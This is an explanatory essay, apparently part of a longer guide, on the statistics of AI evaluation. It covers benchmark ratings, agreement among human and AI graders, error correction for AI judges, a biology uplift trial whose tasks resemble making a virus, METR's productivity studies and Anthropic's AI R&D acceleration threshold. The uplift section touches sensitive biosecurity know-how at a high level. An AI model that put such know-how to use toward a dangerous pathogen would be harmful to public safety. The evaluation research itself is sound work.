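Other ratings compare an AI with people instead of with other AI models. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) used 40 past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions. In each contest, about 1,000 people write programs for problems with no known perfect solution, such as planning short delivery routes, and try to get the best score they can.

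ALE-Bench ranks the AI's program against the original contestants' results and converts the rank into a "performance" figure on a scale like Elo's, usually between 0 and 3,500. Because the human results are fixed, adding a new AI model can't change the scores of older ones, whereas it can on a leaderboard that holds the average score fixed. The unit still depends on who entered each contest.

Average performance combines the results of many contests by taking their arithmetic mean. AtCoder's own rating gives exceptional results more influence, to encourage people to take risks and discourage them from submitting only when they expect to rank highly.

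The choice decides whether OpenAI's o3, at its high setting, was better or worse than the average contestant:

| | Average performance | AtCoder rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 1,044 | 1,456 |
| o4-mini (high) | 841 | 1,194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,373 |
| Average human contestant | 1,260 | 1,414 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower average than o4-mini but a rating 179 points higher. It reached a performance of 1,600 on two of the 40 problems, while o4-mini never did.

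Imajuku and colleagues recommend average performance for AI systems, because one very good result can inflate a rating above what the system usually achieves. The rating's incentives are also unnecessary in this test, since every AI has to attempt the same problems and can't skip contests that don't suit it. Their argument is convincing for anyone who wants to know how an AI will do on a typical new problem. Someone who can run the AI on many problems and keep only its best work would care more about the exceptional results, and would find the full distribution more useful than the average or the rating. In exceptional results, too, o3 was behind, reaching a performance of at least 1,600 on 5% of problems, compared with 24% for the average contestant.

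## Scores given by human and AI graders

In many evaluations, a grader marks one answer at a time instead of choosing between two. The grader might decide whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, or score an essay out of ten. Graders differ in how strict they are and how they read the instructions, so the same answer can get different marks. Evaluators now often use language models as graders because they are cheap. These AI graders mark the work of people or of other models, and they also differ from one another.

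### How far graders agree

Exact agreement is the share of pairs of graders who give an item the same mark. It can be high by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of items at random, they agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), even though their marks contain no information about the items.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement depends on how often the graders use each mark overall. Alpha is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance. The random graders above disagree 18% of the time, as expected, so their alpha is 0. Two graders who each pass half the items and agree on 82% also disagree 18% of the time, but their expected disagreement is 50%, so their alpha is 0.64.

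*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots support or undermine their users' wellbeing. A language model plays the user, and an AI grader decides whether the chatbot showed a particular behaviour. Nineteen outside experts checked some of the conversations. For four measures, four or five experts marked the same nine conversations as pass, borderline or fail. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

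| Measure | Exact agreement | Alpha | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the user learn in stages | 44% | 0.12 | 37% |
| Encourages real-world social connection | 70% | 0.50 | 40% |
| Corrects false impressions of intimacy | 73% | 0.52 | 44% |
| Suggests breaks or limits | 70% | 0.54 | 36% |

The experts agreed slightly more often about intimacy than about breaks, but the alpha for intimacy is lower because chance would produce more agreement on intimacy. Nine conversations are too few to support differences this small. If the five experts had split three to two about intimacy in one conversation instead of all agreeing, exact agreement would have fallen by almost seven percentage points and alpha by about 0.12. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not estimate intervals for these figures.

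The low agreement on learning may reflect an unclear definition rather than careless experts. Some experts distinguished between supporting a learner's reasoning and just giving step-by-step instructions. Others questioned whether "real-world" connection includes talking to people online. A clearer definition might settle these questions, but hiring more experts would not.

The AI grader agreed with the majority of the experts in 83% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar chance-corrected statistic for two graders) of 0.67. When the researchers ran it three times on the same 240 conversations, it gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of them. A disagreement with the experts is not always the AI grader's mistake, because when five experts split three to two, the majority would reverse if one of them in the majority changed their mind.

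### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Suppose an AI grader looks for harmful replies, and evaluators treat human verdicts as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate, the share of all replies that it flags, includes both correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

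Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders. The correction requires the grader to do better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

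If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of replies as harmful, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 8.2%. In 1,000 replies, about 82 would be harmful. The grader would flag 74 of those and 46 of the 918 harmless replies, for a total of 120.

If the same grader flags only 4% of replies, the formula gives (0.04 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or −1.2%, which is impossible for a true rate. The grader should flag 5% of replies even if none are harmful, so 4% must reflect chance or a slightly wrong estimate of specificity. The evaluator can't distinguish the true rate from zero, but that doesn't prove the model never behaves harmfully.

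Scores that aren't corrected for grader errors are too high when a model's true accuracy is low and too low when it is high. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. Its two kinds of error cancel when a model gets 75% of answers right, so it overstates the accuracy of any model that gets fewer right.

The errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If two models' true rates are ten percentage points apart and the grader in the first example makes the same errors on both, it will report a gap of 8.5 points. If it is more lenient towards one model, it can report a difference where none exists.

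### Why rare harmful behaviour is hard to measure

False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. The same grader would flag 5% of replies from a model that never gives a harmful reply, and 5.1% from a model that gives one harmful reply in every 1,000. About 98% of the flags for the second model would be false alarms.

A small error in specificity would hide the difference. If the true specificity is 0.949 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate is off by about 0.12 percentage points, which is more than the rate the evaluator is trying to measure. To estimate specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to mark about 180,000 harmless replies.

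A better method is to have people check every reply that the AI flags. In the earlier example, they would read 120 replies and confirm 74. Dividing 7.4% by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives 8.2% again, without using the specificity. The evaluator still has to find out how many harmful replies the grader misses, and may have few real examples to test this on if the behaviour is rare. Researchers can write harmful replies themselves, but those may be easier to spot than real ones.

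### How the human-marked sample affects the interval

Evaluators estimate an AI grader's error rates by having people mark some of the same replies. If people judge 100 replies harmful and the AI flagged 90 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 0.90. If they judge another 100 harmless and the AI left 95 unflagged, its estimated specificity is 0.95. Both estimates could be several percentage points off, and the final interval has to reflect that uncertainty.

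Lee and colleagues start from this approximate variance for the corrected rate θ:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* replies, *q*₁ is the sensitivity and *q*₀ is the specificity. People marked *m*₁ replies as harmful and *m*₀ as harmless. The first term covers chance variation in the AI-marked replies, the second uncertainty about specificity, and the third uncertainty about sensitivity. The method adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each sample to make the interval more reliable for small samples, then cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%.

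With 1,000 AI-marked replies and the 200 human marks above, the results are:

| Observed rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.2% | 1.5% to 12.8% |
| 4% | −1.2%, reported as 0% | 0% to 3.3% |

If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, the first interval would be only 5.9% to 10.6%. Running the AI grader on more replies would barely narrow the actual interval, which would still be about ten points wide even with an unlimited number of replies.

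About 80% of the variance in the first case comes from the harmless replies in the human-marked sample, because most replies are harmless and a small change in specificity affects every harmless reply. Marking 160 harmless and 40 harmful replies, instead of 100 of each, would narrow the interval to 3.2%–12.6%. Lee and colleagues propose marking about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

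Adding an AI grader doesn't always give a more precise score than human marks alone. If people marked 200 replies drawn at random from the same test and found 8.2% harmful, their marks alone would give a margin of error of about 3.8 points, which is smaller than that of either corrected interval. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected AI score is more precise than human marking alone, and an evaluator should check those conditions before using it. The correction is most useful when the grader is very accurate, or when one human-marked sample can be used for tests of many models.

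Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the human-marked sample differs from the test set, whereas some rival methods become biased. But this can only hold if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, so reusing a sample is risky. For example, if the harmless replies in the human-marked sample were unusually clear, the grader's specificity on the test set might be only 0.90. An observed rate of 12% would then mean a true rate of 2.5%, not 8.2%.

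There is good evidence that a grader's error rate depends on what it has to mark. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models sort students' science answers into five categories. They used item response theory to estimate how good each grader was and how hard each answer was to grade. On the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, Gemma-3-12B chose the right category 17% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B did so 2% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

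Part of this decline results from the method, because the researchers used the mistakes of the same 17 graders to identify hard answers. The differences between graders are more informative. Models with similar overall results differed in how quickly their accuracy fell, and the pattern was broadly similar in a second dataset. As answers got harder, the graders increasingly mislabelled answers from the other four categories as "partially correct", and they often marked hard answers that were only partially correct as "correct". An evaluator who calibrates a grader on clear cases will therefore probably overestimate its accuracy on ambiguous ones.

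The correction also depends on the standard used by the people who marked the sample. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that evaluators have a rule for settling disagreements. On a measure like ImpactBench's staged learning, a different panel could produce different error rates for the same AI grader, and so a different "true" rate.

### Separating strict graders from weak work

When the marks are on a scale, such as 1 to 5, evaluators can estimate each grader's severity, meaning how strictly that grader marks. The many-facet Rasch model extends the Rasch model by adding terms for the grader and the marking criterion. In the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to summaries of texts,

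ln(chance of mark *c* + 1 / chance of mark *c*) = quality − grader's severity − criterion's severity − threshold for that step

Suppose a summary's quality is 1, and the criterion's severity and the threshold are both 0. A lenient grader with a severity of −0.5 is 4.5 times as likely to give the higher of two neighbouring marks as the lower. A strict grader with a severity of 0.5 is only 1.6 times as likely to do so. In the model, this difference comes from the graders' severity, so the summary's estimated quality doesn't depend on which of them marked it.

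This works only if graders mark some of the same essays. If each grader marked different essays, low marks could mean a strict grader or weak essays, and the model couldn't separate the two. The model also assumes that a strict grader is equally strict about everything, so a grader who is harsh on grammar but generous about arguments would fit it badly. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hateful comments, recommends treating a poor fit as information about the graders, the questions or the concept being measured, and not as a reason to adjust the model. Adding a parameter to improve the fit could hide the grader's uneven strictness.

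In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI graders mark practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart on the same essays. Yet all 12 correlated about equally well with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures only whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so subtracting 200 points from every mark a grader gave would leave it unchanged.

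Sunkavalli found that AI graders varied 8 to 15 times as much as trained human graders on a set of English essays, measured by the standard deviation of their severity. The gap between the strictest and most lenient AI graders was 15% to 33% of the mark range, compared with about 1% between two trained people, but these figures exaggerate the difference because the extremes of a larger group are naturally further apart.

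Upgrading an AI grader can also change the marks. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same provider, severity shifted by more than chance could explain, by up to 133 points. A school that switched versions between two years could mistake the shift for a fall in its students' ability. Partway through the study, one grader's provider classed it as a legacy model and Sunkavalli lost access to it, so he has no results from it for the English essays.

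Evaluators can correct for this with anchor essays that people have already marked. They measure how far the AI's marks are from the human ones on these essays and adjust its other marks accordingly. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 anchor essays removed most of the error that this method can remove. The apparent fall of 133 points shrank to 0.1. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of the AI was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays.

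Anchor essays correct an AI grader's general strictness, but not its disagreements with people about particular essays. Asking the AI to mark each essay several times doesn't fix those disagreements either. One or two marks per essay were enough to make a grader consistent with itself, but on three of the four sets of English essays, its marks still had larger errors than a second trained person's.

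Sunkavalli's study is a preprint by one independent researcher, but he fixed his hypotheses before collecting the data and reported those that failed. For instance, he found no convincing case in which adjusting for severity changed which of two graders agreed better with people. The human marks for the Brazilian essays came from practice websites that don't identify the graders, so they are weak evidence that an AI is stricter than official examiners. This doesn't affect the 219-point spread between the AIs.

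Marking instructions can shift the average score as much as the choice of model can. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and compared its ratings with the reviewers'. The model's ratings were on average 1.46 points higher than the reviewers', but only 0.20 points higher when it was given guidance to be selective, including choosing the lower mark when undecided. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the reviewers' hardly changed, rising from 0.377 to 0.387.

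Another version of the instructions told the model to form a rating and then usually lower it by about a point. This brought its average rating to within 0.05 points of the reviewers' average but reduced the rank correlation to 0.321. A matching average is therefore poor evidence that an AI grader can tell good papers from bad ones.

### Testing whether an AI grader is consistent

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test an AI grader in two stages. They first check whether its results stay steady when they add typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to its instructions. Their statistical model treats the quality of each answer as fixed and gives each version of the instructions its own thresholds for each mark and its own slope, which shows how sharply the marks separate good answers from bad ones.

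A grader must meet two conditions to pass. First, answers that get the same mark should have similar estimated quality, and the spread in their estimated quality should change by less than 10% between versions of the instructions. Second, at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality must come from differences between answers, with the rest due to uncertainty in the estimates.

A grader that always prefers longer answers could pass the first stage, since it would be perfectly consistent. The second stage compares the grader with people, using the range and distribution of the estimated qualities. But an AI could match people on both and still disagree with them about which answers are good, so evaluators should also compare the AI's marks with people's marks on each answer.

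A shared checklist can also put an AI grader's judgements on a common scale. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) used an AI to rank documents by how well they answered a search query. Like ratings from votes, the resulting scores have no common zero across queries, so the top-scoring document for one query may be a worse answer than an average-scoring document for another. The AI also answered the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, ranging from whether its topic was relevant to whether it covered the topic in depth. The researchers used these answers to shift and stretch each query's scores onto a common scale.

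This kept the order of documents within each query but made scores comparable across queries. The correlation between queries' average scores and their average human grades rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The researchers checked the result against 7,080 grades from people who couldn't see the AI's scores, which is much stronger evidence than showing that the AI's scores are consistent with each other.

### Partial and full credit

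Even when graders agree on every mark, the score depends on how the evaluator combines the marks. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 615 questions based on business school cases. An AI grader checked each answer against a list of points taken from the instructor's solution. An answer earns the share of points it covers under partial credit, but under full credit it counts only if it covers all of them.

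| Model | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

Both columns describe the same answers, but the gap between the best and worst models grows from 6.8 percentage points to 17.6 when only full credit counts. This is because differences per point compound when an answer must cover every point. If every question had six points and a model covered each one independently 88.4% of the time, it would cover all six 48% of the time (0.884⁶). At 81.6% per point, it would cover all six 30% of the time. Real checklists vary in length and their points aren't independent, but these figures are close to the measured ones.

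With 12 points per question, the first model's full-credit score would fall to 23%, while its partial-credit score would stay at 88.4%. A full-credit score therefore depends heavily on how many points the evaluator divides the work into, so benchmarks with checklists of different lengths can give very different scores for equally good answers.

Patel and colleagues think partial credit is often fairer for open-ended questions, where a good answer need not mention everything in the instructor's solution. This is reasonable for a draft that a person will check and complete. Partial credit is misleading when one omission makes the work useless, as when an AI fills in a form correctly but never submits it. Weighting all points equally causes a similar problem, because missing the main conclusion can lower the score no more than missing a minor detail.

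## Measuring risk by how much AI helps people

Benchmarks, votes and grades mostly rate what an AI system produces, but some risks depend more on what people can do with its help. A chatbot that knows more virology than most experts is dangerous mainly if somebody can use it to make a virus that they couldn't have made without it. Evaluators therefore compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, and call the difference uplift. Because uplift is measured relative to the people without AI, called the control group, the same model can show a large uplift over one group and none over another.

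### Four ways to state one result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

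Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

In one task, they had to keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh containers. With AI, 53 of 77 people succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 without it (55.3%). Evaluators can state this uplift in several ways:

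- **Difference in success rate:** about 14 percentage points.
- **Ratio of success rates:** about 1.25.
- **Odds ratio:** the odds of success were 53 to 24 with AI and 42 to 34 without, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.79.
- **Time saved:** the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average.

All four figures describe the same people, but "1.79 times the odds" sounds far more impressive than "1.25 times the rate". Someone could also report that AI cut failures by 30%.

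The choice of measure even changes which task AI helped with most. The odds ratios below follow from the number of people who succeeded.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4.2 points | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +13.6 points | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.82 |
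| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | +6.3 points | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 points | 1.58 | 1.65 |

Growing cells had the largest difference, but measuring RNA had the largest ratio, based on eight successes against five. None of the five differences was statistically significant.

The control group's success rate limits the ratio. If 78% of people succeed without AI, the ratio can't exceed 1.29, so a policy that applies only when AI doubles the success rate would never apply to that task. For very hard tasks, the ratio can look alarming when little has changed. A rise from one success to two per 10,000 people who try doubles the rate but adds only one success. The difference between the two success rates is better for estimating how many more people would succeed, if the evaluator has some idea of how many would try.

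An odds ratio has no such ceiling, which makes it convenient for statistical models, but readers often mistake it for a ratio of rates. An odds ratio of 3 would raise a success rate from 6.6% to 17.4%, which is 2.7 times as high, but would raise a rate from 55% to 79%, which is only 1.4 times as high.

The time saved also depends on how it is calculated. The six-day figure comes from an average over about 53 days, which counts people who never succeeded roughly as if they had taken the whole period. The median, the day by which half of a group had succeeded, was day 31 with AI and day 45 without, a gap of 14 days. Because people worked on several tasks at once, Hong and colleagues treat these times as a sign of general efficiency, not of speed on one task.

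### Why the same trial gives both 0.8 and 1.4

Hong and colleagues' main outcome, registered before the trial, was whether a person completed three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine people completed all three, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had an effect anywhere in between. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

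After seeing these results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks, which gave them 279 successes to analyze instead of nine. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. It also assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are related, so a clear result on one task influences the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates a ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

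The same model gives 1.32 for the original three-task outcome, so most of the gap between 0.79 and 1.42 comes from using the results of other tasks, and only a little from asking about a typical task.

That is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with every task, but the trial contains some evidence that it doesn't. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, the one task on which the AI group did worse, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Since the main outcome includes DNA assembly, 1.32 may be too high for that outcome, though an estimate from nine people is too noisy to be a better guide. The two intervals overlap so much that the results don't conflict. The trial supports, at most, the conclusion that some uplift was more likely than none, with an estimated probability of 86% for a typical task.

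Adding up the successes across tasks gives a smaller effect. The AI group succeeded in 150 of 385 cases and the internet group in 129 of 380, a ratio of 1.15. The two easiest tasks account for more than three-quarters of these successes, and ratios for easy tasks have little room to rise.

The ratio for a single task also differs from the ratio for a whole project. If AI multiplied the chance of passing each of three independent steps by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of passing all three by 2.7. But the steps in the trial were far from independent. If they had been independent, about one person in the internet group would have completed all three, given the group's success rates, but five did. The steps were linked partly because people had to grow cells before they could produce the virus, and probably also because the same able people did well on several tasks. When success depends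 that much on the person, the gains from separate steps compound less.

### What a trial of this size can detect

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect when the effect is real. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the three tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, so they needed about 75 people per group for a power of 90%. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%.

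The actual success rates were much lower, and a trial with few successes has little power. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a success rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. It would probably have missed the effect if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished. A standard calculation suggests that detecting such an effect with 90% power would take about 440 people in each group.

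Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that these models were harmless, but it is good evidence against the planners' assumption. Under that assumption, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did.

Counting partial progress gives a study more statistical power without recruiting hundreds more people. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. But they suggest that AI helped people start the tasks and get further, even when they didn't finish in eight weeks.

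Uplift can also depend on where the evaluator sets the pass mark. For virus production, 13% of each group reached an intermediate target, giving an uplift ratio of 0.99. The ratio for the final target was 1.54. More AI users reached the final target than the intermediate one. The researchers had lowered the final target after the trial, before they knew who was in which group, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original one.

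### Which novices, with which tools

As with any human baseline, the result applies to the kind of people who were recruited. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. Those who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100. Each additional 15 points nearly doubled the odds of growing cells successfully. A less able control group would probably have had a lower success rate, which would make a higher ratio possible.

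It is hard to predict whether AI would have helped such people more, because they would have had more to gain but might also have been worse at noticing wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the uplift depended on reasoning ability or earlier biology experience, though the trial was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

The measured uplift depends on the tools each group could use as well as on the people. The internet group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers also blocked email and messaging, so nobody could ask a knowledgeable friend. Allowing that might have improved this control group's results and reduced the uplift. The other group used AI models without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial may have measured more help than a member of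 the public would get from the same models with the classifiers on.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Comparing people who had AI with people who had no internet would have credited AI with help that people could get from videos.

An AI-free internet is also becoming unrealistic, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. The researchers used firewalls to block these answers and the chatbots, but four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Future evaluators have to decide whether "internet only" means the internet without AI or the internet as it is now.

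Suppose 6% of novices succeed without any AI, 9% with ordinary search that includes AI answers, and 12% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2.0 compared with the AI-free group, but 1.33 compared with ordinary search. The AI-free group is the better baseline for judging how much AI has added to the danger overall, while ordinary search is better for judging how much releasing one more model would add.

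A developer that used only the second comparison could miss a gradual increase. If five successive models each raised the success rate by a factor of 1.3 over what was already available, each increase would look modest, but together the models would raise the rate by a factor of 3.7. Keeping an AI-free group in at least some trials would reveal the cumulative increase.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is also based on models that are now more than a year old, and participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial.

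### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR used a similar design in 2025 to measure how AI affects the speed of software work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Each developer served as their own control, which matters because programmers' speeds differ so much.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had shortened their work by about 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, about 1.5 times as long as the roughly 80 minutes they believed it had taken.

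Newer models speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers declined to join the follow-up study, or withheld some of their tasks, because they expected AI to save them a lot of time. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut five of them to 50 minutes each and the other five to 10 minutes each. The true saving is 50%, but if the developer withholds the second five, the trial will measure a saving of 17%. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was larger than its raw data suggested.

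Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time per task no longer measures their output. A developer who does two-hour tasks one after another finishes two in four hours. With three agents working in parallel, each task might take four hours, twice as long, but the developer finishes three in that time, which is 50% more output.

In its February update, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people hold back tasks. Higher pay would help, but trials would still need to measure output over a day or a week to account for parallel work. METR also plans to use records of real AI use and carefully worded questionnaires.

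### Asking people how much faster they are

Questionnaires are cheap to run and can cover work that nobody can time, but the answers depend on what the question asks people to estimate. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people said that AI made them about three times as fast, while their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense if people spend some of the saved time on tasks they previously didn't think worth doing.

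Looking back, the same people estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

Estimates from inside Anthropic are much higher. The Indian Express reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR collected these figures from interviews and informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the top of the range, not the average. It adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering and faster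 individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

The phrase "12 times as productive" has no agreed meaning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, under which the company would be just as happy to have no AI if its staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. An employee answering a quick poll may instead be thinking only of the tasks where AI helps most.

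Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company may be developing models much less than 12 times as fast. Suppose staff work takes up half of development time and waiting for computers to run experiments takes up the other half. Making the staff 12 times as fast would then cut a 100-day project to 54 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The polls could therefore be consistent with the benchmark-based estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, though nobody has published how development time is actually divided.

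Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold increase still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. In one common economic model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times the code then gives twice the output if coding is a third of the work (8^(1/3) = 2), or about 2.8 times if it is half.

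Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write with AI, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His estimate is still more informative than the raw eightfold figure, because he makes the missing assumption explicit.

### When a safety policy depends on a multiple

These measurements matter because companies build them into their safety policies. Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

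In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's criticism is fair because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

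The baseline can make a larger difference. In its August report, Anthropic compared its speed with how fast it would be moving without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR instead compared Anthropic with its own past and estimated that its pace had roughly doubled. METR tentatively attributes 80% of this acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that 1-point increase. The pace without AI would then be 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). This factor would be somewhat higher if AI was already contributing during the earlier period.

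The company can therefore have doubled its pace while AI has not doubled it. Other choices give still more answers:

| Measure and baseline | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores, compared with its own earlier trend | 1.9 |
| The same scores, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| The same scores, allowing for a one-off jump from Mythos's larger training run | 1.4 |
| One indicator from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
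| Pace with AI, compared with the estimated pace without it | about 1.7 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | about 12 |

Lorica reports the second figure and adds that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests, according to Rodriguez, that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests, which could explain the second figure. Rodriguez also reports the third figure, which is from the philosopher Toby Ord. Only the staff estimates are clearly above two, and they are the weakest evidence in the table.

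According to thezvi, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its line. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, was less definite. He wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the line, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

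A threshold stated as a multiple also needs a fixed baseline period. If a policy compared each year with the one before, a company that doubled its pace and stayed there would score 2 in the first year and 1 in the second, despite still moving at twice its original pace. A fixed baseline avoids this, but an unusually slow baseline inflates every later multiple. Infobae notes METR's concern that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

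If the policy requires a sustained doubling, it must also specify for how long. A company whose pace is 2.4 times the baseline in one quarter and 1.6 times in the next averages 2 over the half-year but falls below 2 in the second quarter. Unless the policy settles these details in advance, the company can choose the calculation that keeps it below the threshold.

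## Comparing results that rest on different standards

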